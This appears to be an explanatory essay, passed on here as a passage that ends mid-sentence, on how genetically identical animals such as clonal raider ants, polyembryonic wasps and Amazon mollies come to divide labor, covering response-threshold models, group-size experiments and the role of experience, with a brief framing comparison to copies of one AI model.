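# Division of labor among genetically identical animals and among copies of one AI model

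## Clones, castes and division of labor: the basic terms

Division of labor is the pattern in which members of a group differ consistently in the tasks they perform. Honeybee hives and ant nests are familiar examples. Their members usually differ genetically too, because the queen mates and each fertilized egg carries a new mixture of genes. In some animals, though, a whole group descends from one ancestor through asexual reproduction. Biologists call such a group a clone, and they use the same word for each of its members. The members share the same genome, or very nearly the same, yet some tend the young while others forage, fight or breed.

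A similar question has arisen more recently about copies of one AI model. They run on the same trained weights, but one may plan a project while another writes the code and a third checks it.

Distinguishing the genome from the phenotype resolves part of the puzzle. The genome is an individual's full set of DNA, and the phenotype is everything observable about it, including its body, physiology and behavior. A neuron and a skin cell in one person carry the same DNA but differ because different genes are active in them. Whole animals can differ in the same way. The parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* produces two kinds of larva from a single egg. In *Caste-based differences in gene expression in the polyembryonic wasp Copidosoma floridanum* (2006), Donnell and Strand looked for genes more active in one kind than in the other. They isolated 230 gene fragments and checked some from several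 classes of gene, and 85 percent of those checked differed in activity. Because their method selects for differences, the 85 percent is not an estimate for the whole genome. Gene activity is also only part of the explanation, since something must set it differently in animals that began alike.

### Four animals that live in clones

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, feeds on the young of other ants. It has no queens. Every worker can lay unfertilized eggs that grow into daughters, and the whole colony alternates between about 18 days of egg-laying and about 16 days of caring for larvae (Libbrecht, Oxley and Kronauer 2018, *Clonal raider ant brain transcriptomics identifies candidate molecular mechanisms*). While there are larvae to feed, some workers mostly nurse and others mostly forage. A few percent of the ants are intercastes, larger workers with some queen-like traits such as extra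 ovarioles (egg-producing tubes).

*Copidosoma* wasps lay their eggs in the eggs of moths. *Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp* describes how the wasp egg becomes a ball of cells that keeps splitting into new embryos while the caterpillar around it grows. *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum* reports that this can produce more than 2,000 genetically identical individuals. Most larvae eat the caterpillar from within and become adult wasps, but others are sterile soldiers, which have large mandibles and attack competitors inside the same host.

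Social aphids are sap-sucking insects, and many live in galls, hollow growths that the plant forms around them. A founding female bears live daughters without mating, and those daughters bear more. In some species, some of the young serve as soldiers that stab or grip predators, and in some of those species the soldiers never grow up to breed.

Trematodes are parasitic flatworms. A larva that enters a snail multiplies asexually through a stage called the redia (plural rediae). Rediae produce more rediae and the swimming larvae that leave for the next host. Several species also have small rediae with oversized mouthparts. These small rediae attack rival trematodes and seem not to reproduce.

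Biologists measure the genetic similarity of group members by relatedness, written *r*, which is how much more likely two individuals are to share genes than two drawn at random from the population. It is 1 for exact clones and 0.5 for ordinary full siblings. *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant* (Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues, 2013) reports an average of 0.99 in clonal raider ant colonies on Okinawa, with never more than one asexual lineage per colony. The workers also recognized and rejected foreign ants, which helps keep each colony to a single lineage. *Behavioural individuality determines infection risk in clonal ant colonies* (Li, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) cites a within-colony value of 0.996.

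Even the clonal raider ant is not perfectly asexual. In *Rare sex punctuates strict asexual reproduction in the clonal raider ant*, Lacy, Châline and Kronauer (2026) sequenced an ant from a line collected in Taiwan and found that it carried genes from two other known lines in roughly equal parts. They traced this mix to a single mating, probably within the past few hundred years. Such a mating founds a new clone but does not affect the genetic sameness of ants within an existing colony, which the experiments rely on.

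### Caste, polyphenism and totipotency

In polyphenism, one genome produces two or more distinct forms, depending on conditions during development. An aphid mother on a crowded plant can bear daughters that grow wings, while her sister on an uncrowded plant bears wingless ones.

A caste is a set of group members with a lasting role, usually marked by a distinct body or by sterility. The soldier larvae of *Copidosoma* are a clear example. Having wings does not by itself make aphids a caste, because it gives them a distinct body but not a lasting role in a group.

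Biologists have disagreed for decades about what "caste" means. In *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, Boomsma and Gawne (2018) recount that the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, writing in 1911, meant physically different queens and workers. E. O. Wilson later widened the term to any set of colony members that keeps to particular tasks for a long time. By Wilson's definition, older workers that forage are a caste, even though their bodies match those of the nurses. Boomsma and Gawne object that this blurs an evolutionary step that lineages do not reverse. They raise the same objection about "superorganism", a word for a colony so integrated that biologists treat it as one organism, and would reserve it for colonies with physically distinct castes. Their objection is strong for clones, because a raider ant that happens to nurse differs in kind from a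 wasp larva built to fight, and calling both "castes" would hide that difference.

An individual is totipotent if it can perform every role in its group, including reproduction. Clonal raider ants come close to full totipotency. *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* (Ulrich, Kronauer and Tokita, 2019) describes workers that can all nurse, forage and lay eggs. A *Copidosoma* soldier is not totipotent, because it cannot breed.

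### Behavior, habit and body

Roles differ in how easily an individual can leave them. Some are reversible behaviors that last only as long as the conditions that call for them. Libbrecht and colleagues showed this in raider ants by giving larvae to ants that had been laying eggs, taking larvae away from ants that had been nursing, and following gene activity in the ants' brains for four days. Both groups switched to the opposite state, but at different speeds. In ants that received larvae, gene activity reached an intermediate pattern within 24 hours and the full nursing pattern by 96. In ants that lost larvae, it still resembled the nursing pattern at 48 hours, and most of the change came between then and 96. The researchers suggest that ants stop laying quickly and start again slowly because nestmates eat eggs laid among larvae and attack the ants that lay them.

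Other roles are lasting habits, in which the individual could do something else but mostly doesn't. In *Mutualism and division of labour*, Fewell and Bronstein (2025) give the example of lions and bottlenose dolphins, which take hunting positions that experience and learning reinforce. A raider ant that forages day after day while an identical sister stays with the larvae also has a habitual role.

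Some roles are permanent because they are built into a body that cannot change. A *Copidosoma* soldier can never become an adult wasp. Similarly, in most ant species, development has fixed whether an ant is a queen or a worker by the time it is an adult. Libbrecht and colleagues point out that researchers therefore cannot switch an adult from one caste to the other to find out which differences between the castes cause which.

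The distinction is useful for finding causes. Reversible behavior is caused by present conditions. A habit may come from weeks of experience or from a small initial difference that never faded. A fixed body form originates in the embryo or larva.

### Measuring division of labor

Fewell and Bronstein treat division of labor as a measurable property of a group that varies by degree. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, measure it in two ways. The first is variation between individuals, which is the standard deviation, across all ants in a colony, of how much of a task each ant does. The second is consistency over time. They rank the ants by how much they do in each of two consecutive periods, then compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 when the order stays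 the same, around 0 when it is scrambled, and −1 when it is exactly reversed.

Neither number is enough alone, as three invented colonies of four ants each show. The entries give the percentage of time each ant spends foraging on Monday and then on Tuesday.

| Colony | Ant A | Ant B | Ant C | Ant D | Standard deviation on each day | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 10, 30 | 30, 70 | 50, 10 | 70, 50 | 26 | 0 |
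| Near-uniform | 39, 39 | 40, 40 | 41, 41 | 42, 42 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Divided | 10, 10 | 30, 30 | 50, 50 | 70, 70 | 26 | 1 |

In the shuffled colony, the ants differ widely on any one day, but their ranking on one day doesn't predict their ranking on the next. Because they take turns, their averages would converge over a month. In the near-uniform colony, the ranking stays the same every day, but all the ants do practically the same thing. Only the divided colony has both wide differences between ants and a stable ranking.

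Ulrich and her co-authors use "specialization" for the rank correlation, whereas Fewell and Bronstein use it for the degree to which an individual concentrates on one of the available tasks. Ant C in the divided colony forages exactly half the time, so it is hardly specialized in the ordinary sense, but it still contributes to a correlation of 1 because its place in the ranking never changes. It is safer to call the rank correlation "consistency" and to keep "specialization" for how closely one individual sticks to one task over time.

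Studying division of labor in real ants also requires something to measure. Ulrich and colleagues filmed 120 colonies and tracked each ant with software. Ants nurse larvae at the nest and forage away from it, so the team measured how widely each ant's positions scattered around their center. An ant that stays with the larvae scores low, and one that roams scores high. The measure is a proxy for the task, since an ant that wanders without looking for food would also score high.

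In *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual ants contributed to one task. They set up 36 colonies of four or eight raider ants, all from one clonal line and all 77 days old, and placed a dead worker of another ant species in each dish on three occasions. Each ant's defense score was the share of its encounters with the intruder in which it tried to sting, multiplied by the logarithm of one plus its total stinging time in seconds. Scores within a colony in a single trial could range from 0, for an ant that met the intruder 14 times and never stung, to 4.66, for one that stung in 13 of 18 encounters, for more than ten minutes in total. The ants clearly differed in how much they defended, but the evidence that each ant behaved consistently is weaker. Rank correlations between successive trials were between 0.17 and 0.46,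 and the lowest, from the first two trials in the four-ant colonies, could have been due to chance. An ant's behavior in one trial predicted its behavior in the next to some extent, but much less than membership in a fixed soldier caste would.

*Understanding Microbial Divisions of Labor* (Zhang, Claessen and Rozen, 2016) counts a split of tasks as division of labor only if it raises the group's fitness, and notes that researchers have tested this in just a handful of microbes. Fewell and Bronstein leave benefit out of the definition because a division of labor can arise spontaneously, or by coercion, without helping anyone. Their definition is easier to work with because researchers can establish that the ants differ before asking what good the difference does them.

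### Hamilton's rule and what it leaves out

A soldier that never breeds looks like a problem for natural selection, because its own line ends with it. The standard answer comes from the British biologist W. D. Hamilton. His theory of inclusive fitness counts the copies of its genes that an individual passes on through its own offspring together with those it passes on by helping relatives to reproduce. Selection favors helping when

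*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipients gain, and *r* is the relatedness between them.

Suppose a larva that becomes a soldier gives up the 10 offspring it would otherwise have had. Among exact clones *r* is 1, so a sister's offspring counts as much as the larva's own, and selection favors soldiering if it adds more than 10 offspring to the rest of the group. Among full siblings, with *r* at 0.5, it must add more than 20. In a raider ant colony with an *r* of 0.996, the break-even point is 10.04, which is too close to 10 to tell apart in the field.

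When a caterpillar contains both a male and a female clone of *Copidosoma*, the female soldiers kill most of the males. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* presents a simple model in which the killing helps pass on the genes of both the killers and the dead males. The adult wasps mate among themselves, so a few surviving males are enough to fertilize the females, and each survivor carries the same genome as the males that died. The model's optimal killing rate is roughly 94 to 98 percent, which agrees well with broods from the field. Raider ant workers, though highly related, also attack and eventually kill nestmates whose ovaries are active at the wrong time. The usual explanation is that stray egg-laying would disrupt the colony's shared cycle.

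Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which helping is favored, but it does not determine which individuals help. The inequality gives the same result for each of eight raider ants of the same age, yet if all eight guard the entrance, the colony's larvae starve. Something outside the rule must lead the ants to take different roles. The rule also does not explain how an animal comes to take up its role, and by itself it does not fix how many helpers a clone should make. That number depends on how much each additional soldier reduces the clone's reproduction and how much protection it still adds.

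### Why clones make a clean test

In an ordinary ant colony, foragers tend to be older than nurses, and if the queen has mated with several males, the two groups may also have different fathers. If foragers carry more parasites, the reason could be their work, their age or their genes. Comparing members of a clone, which are genetically identical, rules out genetic differences. In clonal raider ants, workers also emerge in batches, so experimenters can rule out age by comparing workers from the same batch.

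Li, Bhat and their co-authors exposed colonies of age-matched worker ants from one clone to parasitic nematode worms, which wait on the ground and attach themselves to passing ants. By the end of the first colony cycle, 90 percent of the sampled foragers were infected, compared with 33 percent of the nurses. Infection does not seem to have turned ants into foragers, since in a separate tracking experiment workers in infected colonies spent about 6 percent of their time outside the nest, compared with about 14 percent in uninfected colonies. The ants' own behavior is therefore the likely source of the difference in infection, a conclusion that would have been hard to draw from a colony of mixed parentage.

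Genetically identical ants can still differ in other ways. Two clone-mates may have eaten unequal amounts as larvae, grown to different sizes, or had different luck on their first trip outside. Researchers can reduce these differences by rearing the ants together and sorting them by size, but they cannot eliminate them. In the defense experiment, 77-day-old ants that were nearly identical in genes and age and had been reared in the same conditions still differed in how readily they attacked. Li and colleagues attributed this to variation in response thresholds. An individual's response threshold for a task is the stimulus strength at which it has an even chance of taking up the task.

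## How identical ants split tasks: response thresholds and group size

Differences in response threshold can produce lasting roles because nestmates respond to the same need, and their work reduces it. Suppose one ant forages when the larvae are slightly hungry and another only when they are very hungry. The first ant keeps the larvae fed, so they rarely get hungry enough for the second to go. Neither ant has to know what the other is doing. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* traces the simplest mathematical form of this idea to a model by Bonabeau and colleagues, who started with a colony of two groups of workers. Later versions varied the number of tasks and colony size, or let thresholds change with experience.

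### The fixed-threshold model

In the version that Ulrich and colleagues simulated in 2021, a colony has two tasks, which can stand for foraging and nursing, and time passes in steps. Each task has a stimulus *s*, a number that represents how badly the colony needs the work. From one step to the next it changes like this:

*s*(*t* + 1) = *s*(*t*) + δ − (total work)/*n*

The demand rate δ is how much the need grows in a step if no ants work. Total work is the number of ants on the task multiplied by their efficiency α, and *n* is the colony size. Dividing total work by *n* makes demand grow in proportion to the colony, so 16 ants with 16 larvae have the same need per ant as 4 ants with 4 larvae.

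An idle ant meets the two stimuli in random order. At each one it takes up the task with probability

*P* = *s*^η / (*s*^η + θ^η)

where θ is the ant's threshold for that task. When *s* equals θ, the probability is one half, whatever the value of η. The exponent η sets how sharply the ant's response changes around that point. If the ant takes up neither task, it stays idle until the next step. A working ant pays no attention to the stimuli and quits with a constant probability τ per step, so with τ at 0.2 a bout of work lasts five steps on average. Each ant receives its thresholds at random at the start of the simulation, one for each task, and keeps them to the end.

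With η = 2 and a stimulus of 10, an ant with a threshold of 10 responds with probability 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. An ant with a threshold of 20 responds with probability 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. The first ant is two and a half times as likely to start work, but that difference is too small to give the two ants distinct roles.

The rest comes from the feedback, because the stimulus does not stay at 10. It levels off only when the ants' work removes as much stimulus per step as the demand rate adds. With δ = 0.6 and α = 2, an average of 30 percent of the colony must be working on the task. An ant that starts with probability *P* and quits with probability τ spends a fraction *P*/(*P* + τ) of its time working. For a large colony with a single task and τ = 0.2, one can then solve for the stimulus that keeps 30 percent of the ants working on average.

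| Colony | Stimulus settles at | Time at work, threshold 10 | Time at work, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ants with threshold 10 | 3.1 | 30% | – |
| All ants with threshold 20 | 6.1 | – | 30% |
| Half of each | 4.2 | 43% | 17% |

In separate colonies, the two kinds of ant work equally hard, but the less sensitive ants let the stimulus grow twice as large first. In the mixed colony, the stimulus settles at 4.2. This is higher than the sensitive ants would allow on their own, so they work more than before, but it is too low for the less sensitive ants to respond very often, so they work less. The ants' thresholds and the colony's total work haven't changed, but the sensitive ants now do two and a half times as much of that work as the others.

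The split becomes more extreme as η increases. At very high values, the response is all or nothing, and an ant starts work as soon as the stimulus passes its threshold. In the same mixed colony, the stimulus would then hover around 10. The sensitive ants would spend 60 percent of their time on the task, and the others would never do it. Replacing the threshold of 20 with one of 11 would give the same result, because the sensitive ants would still start work before the stimulus reached 11. A 10 percent difference in threshold can therefore separate ants that do the task from ants that never do it. An ant that never forages isn't necessarily idle, because it may have a low threshold for nursing.

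Real insects seem to have something like these thresholds. *Ants in a Labyrinth* cites good evidence for them in ants, bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and termites. In clonal raider ants, much of the stimulus comes from the larvae, which solicit food and care and induce workers to forage. Ulrich, Burns and colleagues measured how workers respond to larvae by tracking the workers' behavior and the size of their developing eggs in colonies with different ratios of workers to larvae.

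### Colonies of one to sixteen ants

Ulrich, Saragosti and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour*, looked for the group size at which ants begin to divide labor. They also asked how ants benefit from living in small groups of similar members, as the first social groups probably were. Clonal raider ants suit this second question because the workers are nearly totipotent and so could in principle live alone.

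Gizmodo reported that the team set up colonies of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 workers, seven or eight colonies of each size, with as many larvae as workers. Inside Science's *Ant Experiment May Show the Origins of the Insects' Teamwork* (2018) gives a total of 112 colonies, filmed by 32 cameras for roughly 40 days. Eight colonies of each size would make only 56, but the team found similar patterns in two clonal lines, so the larger figure may count a set of colonies for each line. The ants in each colony were genetically identical and the same age, and the researchers gave every colony the same amount of food per larva. They followed the colonies through both phases of the cycle, egg-laying and brood care.

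Division of labor appeared in colonies of as few as six ants, with some mostly staying in the nest and others mostly going out. Both components of division of labor increased with colony size, as ants differed more from one another in how far they roamed and each kept more consistently to its own pattern. Six was the smallest colony size at which the team could detect division of labor, but nothing suggests a sharp boundary there.

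In their account of the experiment for general readers, Ulrich and colleagues write that ants in larger colonies also lived longer and had more offspring, and that the offspring grew faster. Daniel Kronauer, the senior researcher, told Gizmodo that he had not expected the larvae to develop faster, since only the size of the group had changed. Larger colonies were also more stable, in that they almost always had at least one ant at the nest with the larvae, while small colonies often left the larvae unattended.

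The fixed-threshold model easily reproduced the experimental results with only small built-in differences between ants and a shared stimulus, as the lead researcher recounts in *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants*. The researchers had at first thought that ants must influence one another directly to produce these patterns. Christopher Tokita and Corina Tarnita, the theorists on the team, ran the fixed-threshold model as a baseline for a model with social interactions that they had set out to build. Raider ants may still influence one another directly, but the data can be explained without it.

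The experiment doesn't establish whether division of labor itself improves fitness. Jennifer Fewell, a behavioral ecologist outside the team, told Inside Science that it shows emergent division of labor affecting fitness. But the researchers varied group size, and both division of labor and fitness rose with it. James O'Dwyer, another outside scientist, asked in Gizmodo whether more varied behavior would speed up the larvae's development without a larger group. Answering that would require comparing colonies of equal size that differ in how far they divide their work. The team used the model to study the question instead.

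### Why a larger colony is steadier

Homeostasis is the maintenance of stable conditions. In the model, a colony has good homeostasis if its stimuli stay near their average instead of swinging as tasks are neglected for a long time and then suddenly worked on. *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* reports that larger colonies had better homeostasis, mainly because of their size and to a smaller extent because of their greater division of labor.

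Simple probability explains much of the effect of group size. Suppose each ant spends 30 percent of its time at a task, independently of the others. A lone ant then leaves the task unattended 70 percent of the time. The task is unattended 24 percent of the time in a colony of four, 12 percent in a colony of six, and 0.3 percent in a colony of sixteen. This happens even though the ants in the calculation are interchangeable and have no roles. The stimulus depends on the fraction of the colony at work, and random variation in that fraction shrinks with the square root of colony size, so going from 4 ants to 16 halves it. Real ants also respond to neglected tasks, which should shorten the gaps further.

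The steadier stimulus helps to explain why division of labor increases with colony size. Only sensitive ants are likely to respond to a low need, but nearly all ants respond to an urgent one. With η at 2 and a stimulus of 4, an ant with a threshold of 10 is 3.6 times as likely to start work as one with a threshold of 20. If the task is neglected and the stimulus climbs to 20, the first ant is only 1.6 times as likely to start. Small colonies have more of these emergencies, and each one disrupts the ants' usual pattern of work. In a large colony the stimulus stays in the range where thresholds make the most difference. Netz, Fawcett and colleagues (2025), in *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour*, likewise attribute the rise in specialization in the 2018 model to better homeostasis and less randomness in each ant's choice of task. So specialization in this model is partly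 a result of the group running smoothly, though people usually think of it as the cause.

Kronauer said in Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social* that group size can have an effect without specialization, but that specialization strengthens the effect. A likely reason is that ants with different thresholds join a task one after another as the need grows. If all the ants had the same threshold and a sharp response, they would start together, do more than the task required, and leave nobody on the other task.

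The researchers could not measure hunger inside a colony, so they tested the prediction about stability indirectly. They went back to the tracking data and found that ants in larger colonies did perform the tasks more consistently, Tokita explained in Princeton University's *Ant-y social*. This supports the link between size and stability. Only the model separates how much of the gain came from size and how much from specialization, because the two increased together in the living colonies.

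Netz and colleagues offer a different explanation of why larger groups divide labor more. Their simulated animals have no fixed thresholds. They get better at a task by doing it, up to twice their starting competence, and they choose tasks by weighing their own competence against the group's needs. Even when the researchers made them consider only the group's needs, the animals changed tasks fewer than 1.5 times in a lifetime on average, compared with about 17 times if they had chosen at random between two tasks. Once the animals are spread across the tasks, none has a reason to switch until a death or an arrival upsets the balance. One death removes a fifth of the workforce in a group of 5, but so little of it in a group of 33 that the survivors keep their tasks.

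This could matter in cooperative fish or birds, where members come and go over a long period. It is a less natural explanation for the 2018 experiment, which lasted about six weeks and used ants of the same age from a species that lives for about a year. Still, it shows that more specialization in larger groups is not by itself evidence of fixed thresholds.

### Colony defense

Colony defense allows a more direct test than tracking where ants go, because researchers can present the stimulus themselves and watch how each ant responds. Li and colleagues did this by putting a dead ant of another species into colonies of four or eight raider ant workers. The dead ant could not fight back or run away, so any difference in response came from the raider ants. Since raider ants eat the young of other ants, the researchers first checked that they did not treat the intruder as food. In pilot trials,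 the raider ants attacked the dead workers but did not eat them, whereas they ate the other species' young without attacking them.

A third of the colonies had no brood, a third had one young larva per worker, and a third had one pupa per worker. With two colony sizes, this made six combinations, each with six colonies. The team filmed each colony undisturbed for an hour, then ran the three trials at one-hour intervals and scored the first 20 minutes of each trial.

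Ants in colonies of eight differed more in their defense scores than ants in colonies of four, where the average standard deviation was 0.82. Because sample size alone can affect the standard deviation, the researchers drew four ants at random from each colony of eight, calculated the standard deviation, and repeated this a thousand times. The results fell between 0.92 and 1.17 in 95 percent of cases, so the difference in sample size does not explain the gap. Being in a larger group seems to have made the ants differ more.

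The evidence that ants also became more consistent in larger colonies is weaker. Rank correlations between successive trials were higher in colonies of eight than in colonies of four, but only by 0.11 for the first pair of trials and 0.05 for the second. Even in colonies of four, the correlation between the second and third trials was 0.41, so the ants already differed somewhat consistently. In the tracking experiment, division of labor appeared at a group size of six, but the two results do not conflict because the experiments used different tasks and measures.

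Colonies with pupae made about 49 more attempts to sting intruders over the three trials than colonies without brood. Colonies with larvae fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either. Li and colleagues point out that a pupa represents about 20 days of care, and that adult ants drink the nutritious fluid pupae produce when they molt, so pupae may be more worth defending. The type of brood had no detectable effect on the variation between ants, which suggests that colonies with pupae raise their defense generally rather than relying on a few specialists for the extra stinging.

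General restlessness did not clearly explain why some ants had high defense scores. In great tits and some other animals, bold individuals both explore more and fight more, and biologists call a correlated set of traits like this a behavioral syndrome. To look for one in raider ants, the team divided each dish into a grid of 2-millimeter squares and measured how evenly each ant had spread its time over them in the hour before the first intruder arrived. Ants that explored more met the intruder more often but were no more likely to sting it when they did. The time an ant spent moving did not reliably predict its defense score either, although that result was closer to statistical significance (*p* = 0.072), and a larger experiment might find a weak link.

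This matters for the threshold model, which gives each task its own threshold. If the same ants had been quicker to do every task, a single difference in general activity would have explained the data just as well. Li and colleagues suggest that the syndromes found in other social insects may partly reflect differences in age, genes or body type, which their experiment excluded.

### Does division of labor make defense better?

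Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim in a preprint of the same experiment, *Division of labour underlies efficient colony defence in a clonal ant*. They reported that colonies whose members differed more in their defense scores also stung the intruder more in total (*p* = 0.008), across colony sizes and types of brood. They acknowledged that this was a correlation, but took its consistency as a sign that division of labor and efficiency are directly linked.

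The version published in 2025 under a new title, *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, no longer makes this claim, and its analysis of total stings now considers only colony size and brood. The researchers also added each colony's mean defense score to their analysis of what makes colonies vary. The score was by far the strongest predictor, with a test statistic of 82.5 compared with 5.1 for colony size. In the preprint, variation had appeared to decline from trial to trial, but that decline was no longer significant once the mean score was included.

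The correlation in the preprint is weak support for the earlier claim because it could have a purely statistical cause: colonies that sting more will tend to show more variation among their ants even if dividing the labor does nothing for them. If four ants have defense scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the standard deviation is 1.3. If the whole colony becomes twice as aggressive, the scores become 0, 2, 4 and 6 and the standard deviation rises to 2.6, but each ant still does the same share of the defending. A colony in which no ant stings has no variation at all.

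Both versions also defined "efficiency" narrowly, as the total number of stinging attempts an intruder received, on the assumption that more stings would more often kill or repel a live intruder. Colonies of eight scored higher than colonies of four, as expected with twice as many ants to sting. The measure leaves out what the colony expended or lost in defending itself, and the work that went undone meanwhile.

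The experiment therefore does not show that a colony gains from dividing the work of defense. The preprint also mentions an experiment in which more specialized acorn ant colonies did worse at rescuing their brood during attacks. Given this and the 2018 result that most of the improvement in stability comes from having more ants, the case that specialization greatly benefits small clonal groups is fairly weak. The ants may divide labor because the feedback between need and work leads them to, whether or not it helps them much.

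### What the model takes as given

The fixed-threshold model is simple partly because it assumes that all the ants perceive the same stimulus, wherever they are. A real nurse is surrounded by larvae and a forager isn't, so they have different information about what the colony needs. According to *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, simulations that spread one task over space behave much like the simple model, but with several tasks the layout alone can keep individuals on one task for a while, even without thresholds. The basic model also assumes that every ant is equally efficient. When Ulrich and colleagues mixed different kinds of raider ant in 2021, they could reproduce the results with the model only after letting efficiency and the larvae's demands vary too.

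The most important assumption is that the ants start with different thresholds. Tokita and Tarnita (2020), in *Social influence and interaction bias can drive emergent behavioural specialization*, showed that in an all-or-nothing version of the model, no division of labor emerges if every ant has the same fixed thresholds. Chance still decides which ants are foraging at a given moment, but over time they all do equal shares. To get a lasting division with fixed thresholds, the researchers had to vary the initial thresholds, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the average. They also built a version in which ants start out identical and shift one another's thresholds when they meet.

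Some models produce division of labor without any differences in threshold. In *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, an animal forages when its own food reserves run low and nurses when they are full. An animal living alone would alternate between the two. When foragers share what they bring back, the animals at the nest can stay fed without leaving, and individuals that began the same settle into lasting roles. Unlike the raider ants in the 2018 experiment, these simulated groups divided labor about equally well at every size, although in small groups the outcome could depend on details such as whether the number of members was odd or even.

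Researchers can't easily choose between such models by watching behavior, because they usually infer an ant's threshold from the behavior they want to explain. If an ant seldom stings, for example, they infer that it has a high threshold for stinging. The defense experiment improves on this by controlling the stimulus, correcting for how often each ant met it, and checking whether an ant's response in one trial predicted its response in the next. But it did not vary the strength of the stimulus, which is necessary to find each ant's threshold. Ulrich and colleagues note that such measurements are rare and very difficult.

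The model explains how a small difference between ants can grow into a role, but not where that difference comes from. In 2018, Kronauer told Gizmodo that ants his team had made as alike as they could still seemed to vary in their tendencies, and he asked where the variation came from. In 2025, Li and colleagues still called this an important, unanswered question. They suggest that the variation may begin with small chance differences in temperature or feeding while the ants are larvae.

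## Where individual differences come from: chance and experience

Chance differences of this kind are hard to remove, even in animals that grow up alone. The Amazon molly is an all-female freshwater fish. A female must mate with a male of a related species for her embryos to develop, but her young are genetic copies of her. They need no parental care, so researchers can move each one to its own tank the day it is born.

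In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) raised 107 mollies from 13 mothers of one clonal line in identical tanks and filmed each fish for 12 hours a day over its first 28 days. They split each brood between two water systems. One system contained a predatory fish, which the researchers fed a small molly twice a week, so the young fish in that system could smell a predator and injured prey.

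The researchers measured individuality by repeatability, the share of variation in a behavior that comes from lasting differences between individuals. Over the whole month, such differences accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how long the fish stayed near a shelter. Which mother a fish had accounted for only 2 percent, and the rest was variation within each fish. Repeatability was low at birth but passed 50 percent by the end of the four weeks. For swimming speed, the mother accounted for 66 percent of the variation and other differences between individuals for 6 percent. The 66 percent estimate is rough, with a credible interval of 37 to 89 percent, because there were only 13 mothers. A mother's own speed did not predict the speed of her young, so the researchers suspect less visible influences, such as the nutrients and hormones she passes to her embryos.

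The smell of the predator made the fish slower on average and kept them nearer the shelter, but they still differed from one another as much as the fish in clean water. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth. Their evidence is good for swimming speed, because the mother had a large effect on it. It is weaker for shelter use, because the fish were inconsistent at first and became consistent later. Differences in shelter use may have been present at birth but taken weeks to show, or small accidents after birth may have added up.

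Individual differences don't seem to require social contact either. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, found substantial differences among mollies isolated at birth, and more social contact did not change the amount of variation. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* lists similar findings in genetically uniform fruit flies, inbred mice and clonal pea aphids.

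Raider ants of the same age and clone are therefore probably not exactly alike. The fish studies leave open whether an event later in life can lead two similar animals to take on different roles.

### Ants that always found food and ants that never did

Fabien Ravary, Emmanuel Lecoutey and their co-authors tested this by controlling the luck of clonal raider ants. Their paper, *Individual experience alone can generate lasting division of labor in ants*, appeared in *Current Biology* in 2007, and Lecoutey reprinted it in his 2009 doctoral thesis, *Différenciation sociale et sa régulation au sein d’un clone*.

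The team set up four colonies, each with 80 workers that had emerged from their pupae at the same time, and marked every worker with its own color code. For their first month, the ants stayed shut in the nest and could not forage. Over the next 16 days, the team opened each nest 22 times, for three hours at a time. Ten older foragers in each colony went out first and recruited the marked ants to follow them.

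Whenever a marked ant left the nest, an experimenter picked it up with soft forceps and put it in one of two cups. One cup held plenty of prey and the other was empty. Each ant went into the same cup every time. The walls of both cups were too slippery to climb, so even the ants that found prey could not carry any home. The experimenters fed the whole colony separately, through a trapdoor in the nest.

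After some ants died or lost their marks, 125 successful and 130 unsuccessful ants remained for the analysis of the training period. The successful ants kept going out at a high rate, while the unsuccessful ones went out less and less often and took longer to leave the nest. The difference in delay was statistically clear after seven sessions, or three and a half days.

The team then removed the older foragers and closed the nests for 18 days while the ants laid eggs. When the next foraging phase began, they left the nests open so that any ant could go out. They recorded each ant's activity 40 times between 18 and 32 days after training ended. By then, 107 successful and 102 unsuccessful ants remained. The ants that had always found prey explored more and rested farther from the brood. Those that had never found any did more of the brood care and rested on or close to the brood. All these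 differences were significant at *p* < 0.001.

The design rules out most of the usual explanations for a division of labor. The ants in each colony were the same age, came from the same clone, had grown up together, and did not differ visibly in size or shape. Clonal raider ants have no dominance hierarchy that could have pushed some of them out of the nest. The team also removed each new batch of pupae before the adults emerged, so no younger workers could take over the nursing.

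The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of foraging success. As Ravary and colleagues point out, the ants that gave up foraging spent more time with the brood, which may have made them readier to nurse. The experiment also had no untrained ants for comparison. The changes during training suggest that failure discouraged ants more than success encouraged them, but the two groups shared a nest, so each could affect how much work was left for the other. The team also did not report in the published methods how it assigned ants to cups. If the assignment was not random, the two groups may have differed from the start.

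Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment. Fifteen years later, Tanaka, Hojo and Shimoji (2022), in *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance*, still called the experimental evidence on individual experience sparse. The nearest parallel in another clonal ant is *Increased grooming after repeated brood care provides sanitary benefits* (2014), in which *Platythyrea punctata* workers tended larvae in nine consecutive trials. The practice made them groom larvae more. This supports the idea that experience changes later behavior, but it concerns how an ant performs one task rather than which of two tasks it takes up.

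### Threshold reinforcement

Nine years before the raider ant experiment, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, had worked out how experience could create specialists. They took the fixed-threshold model and let each ant's threshold θ for a task change with what the ant does. In each time step, the procedure for one ant and one task is as follows:

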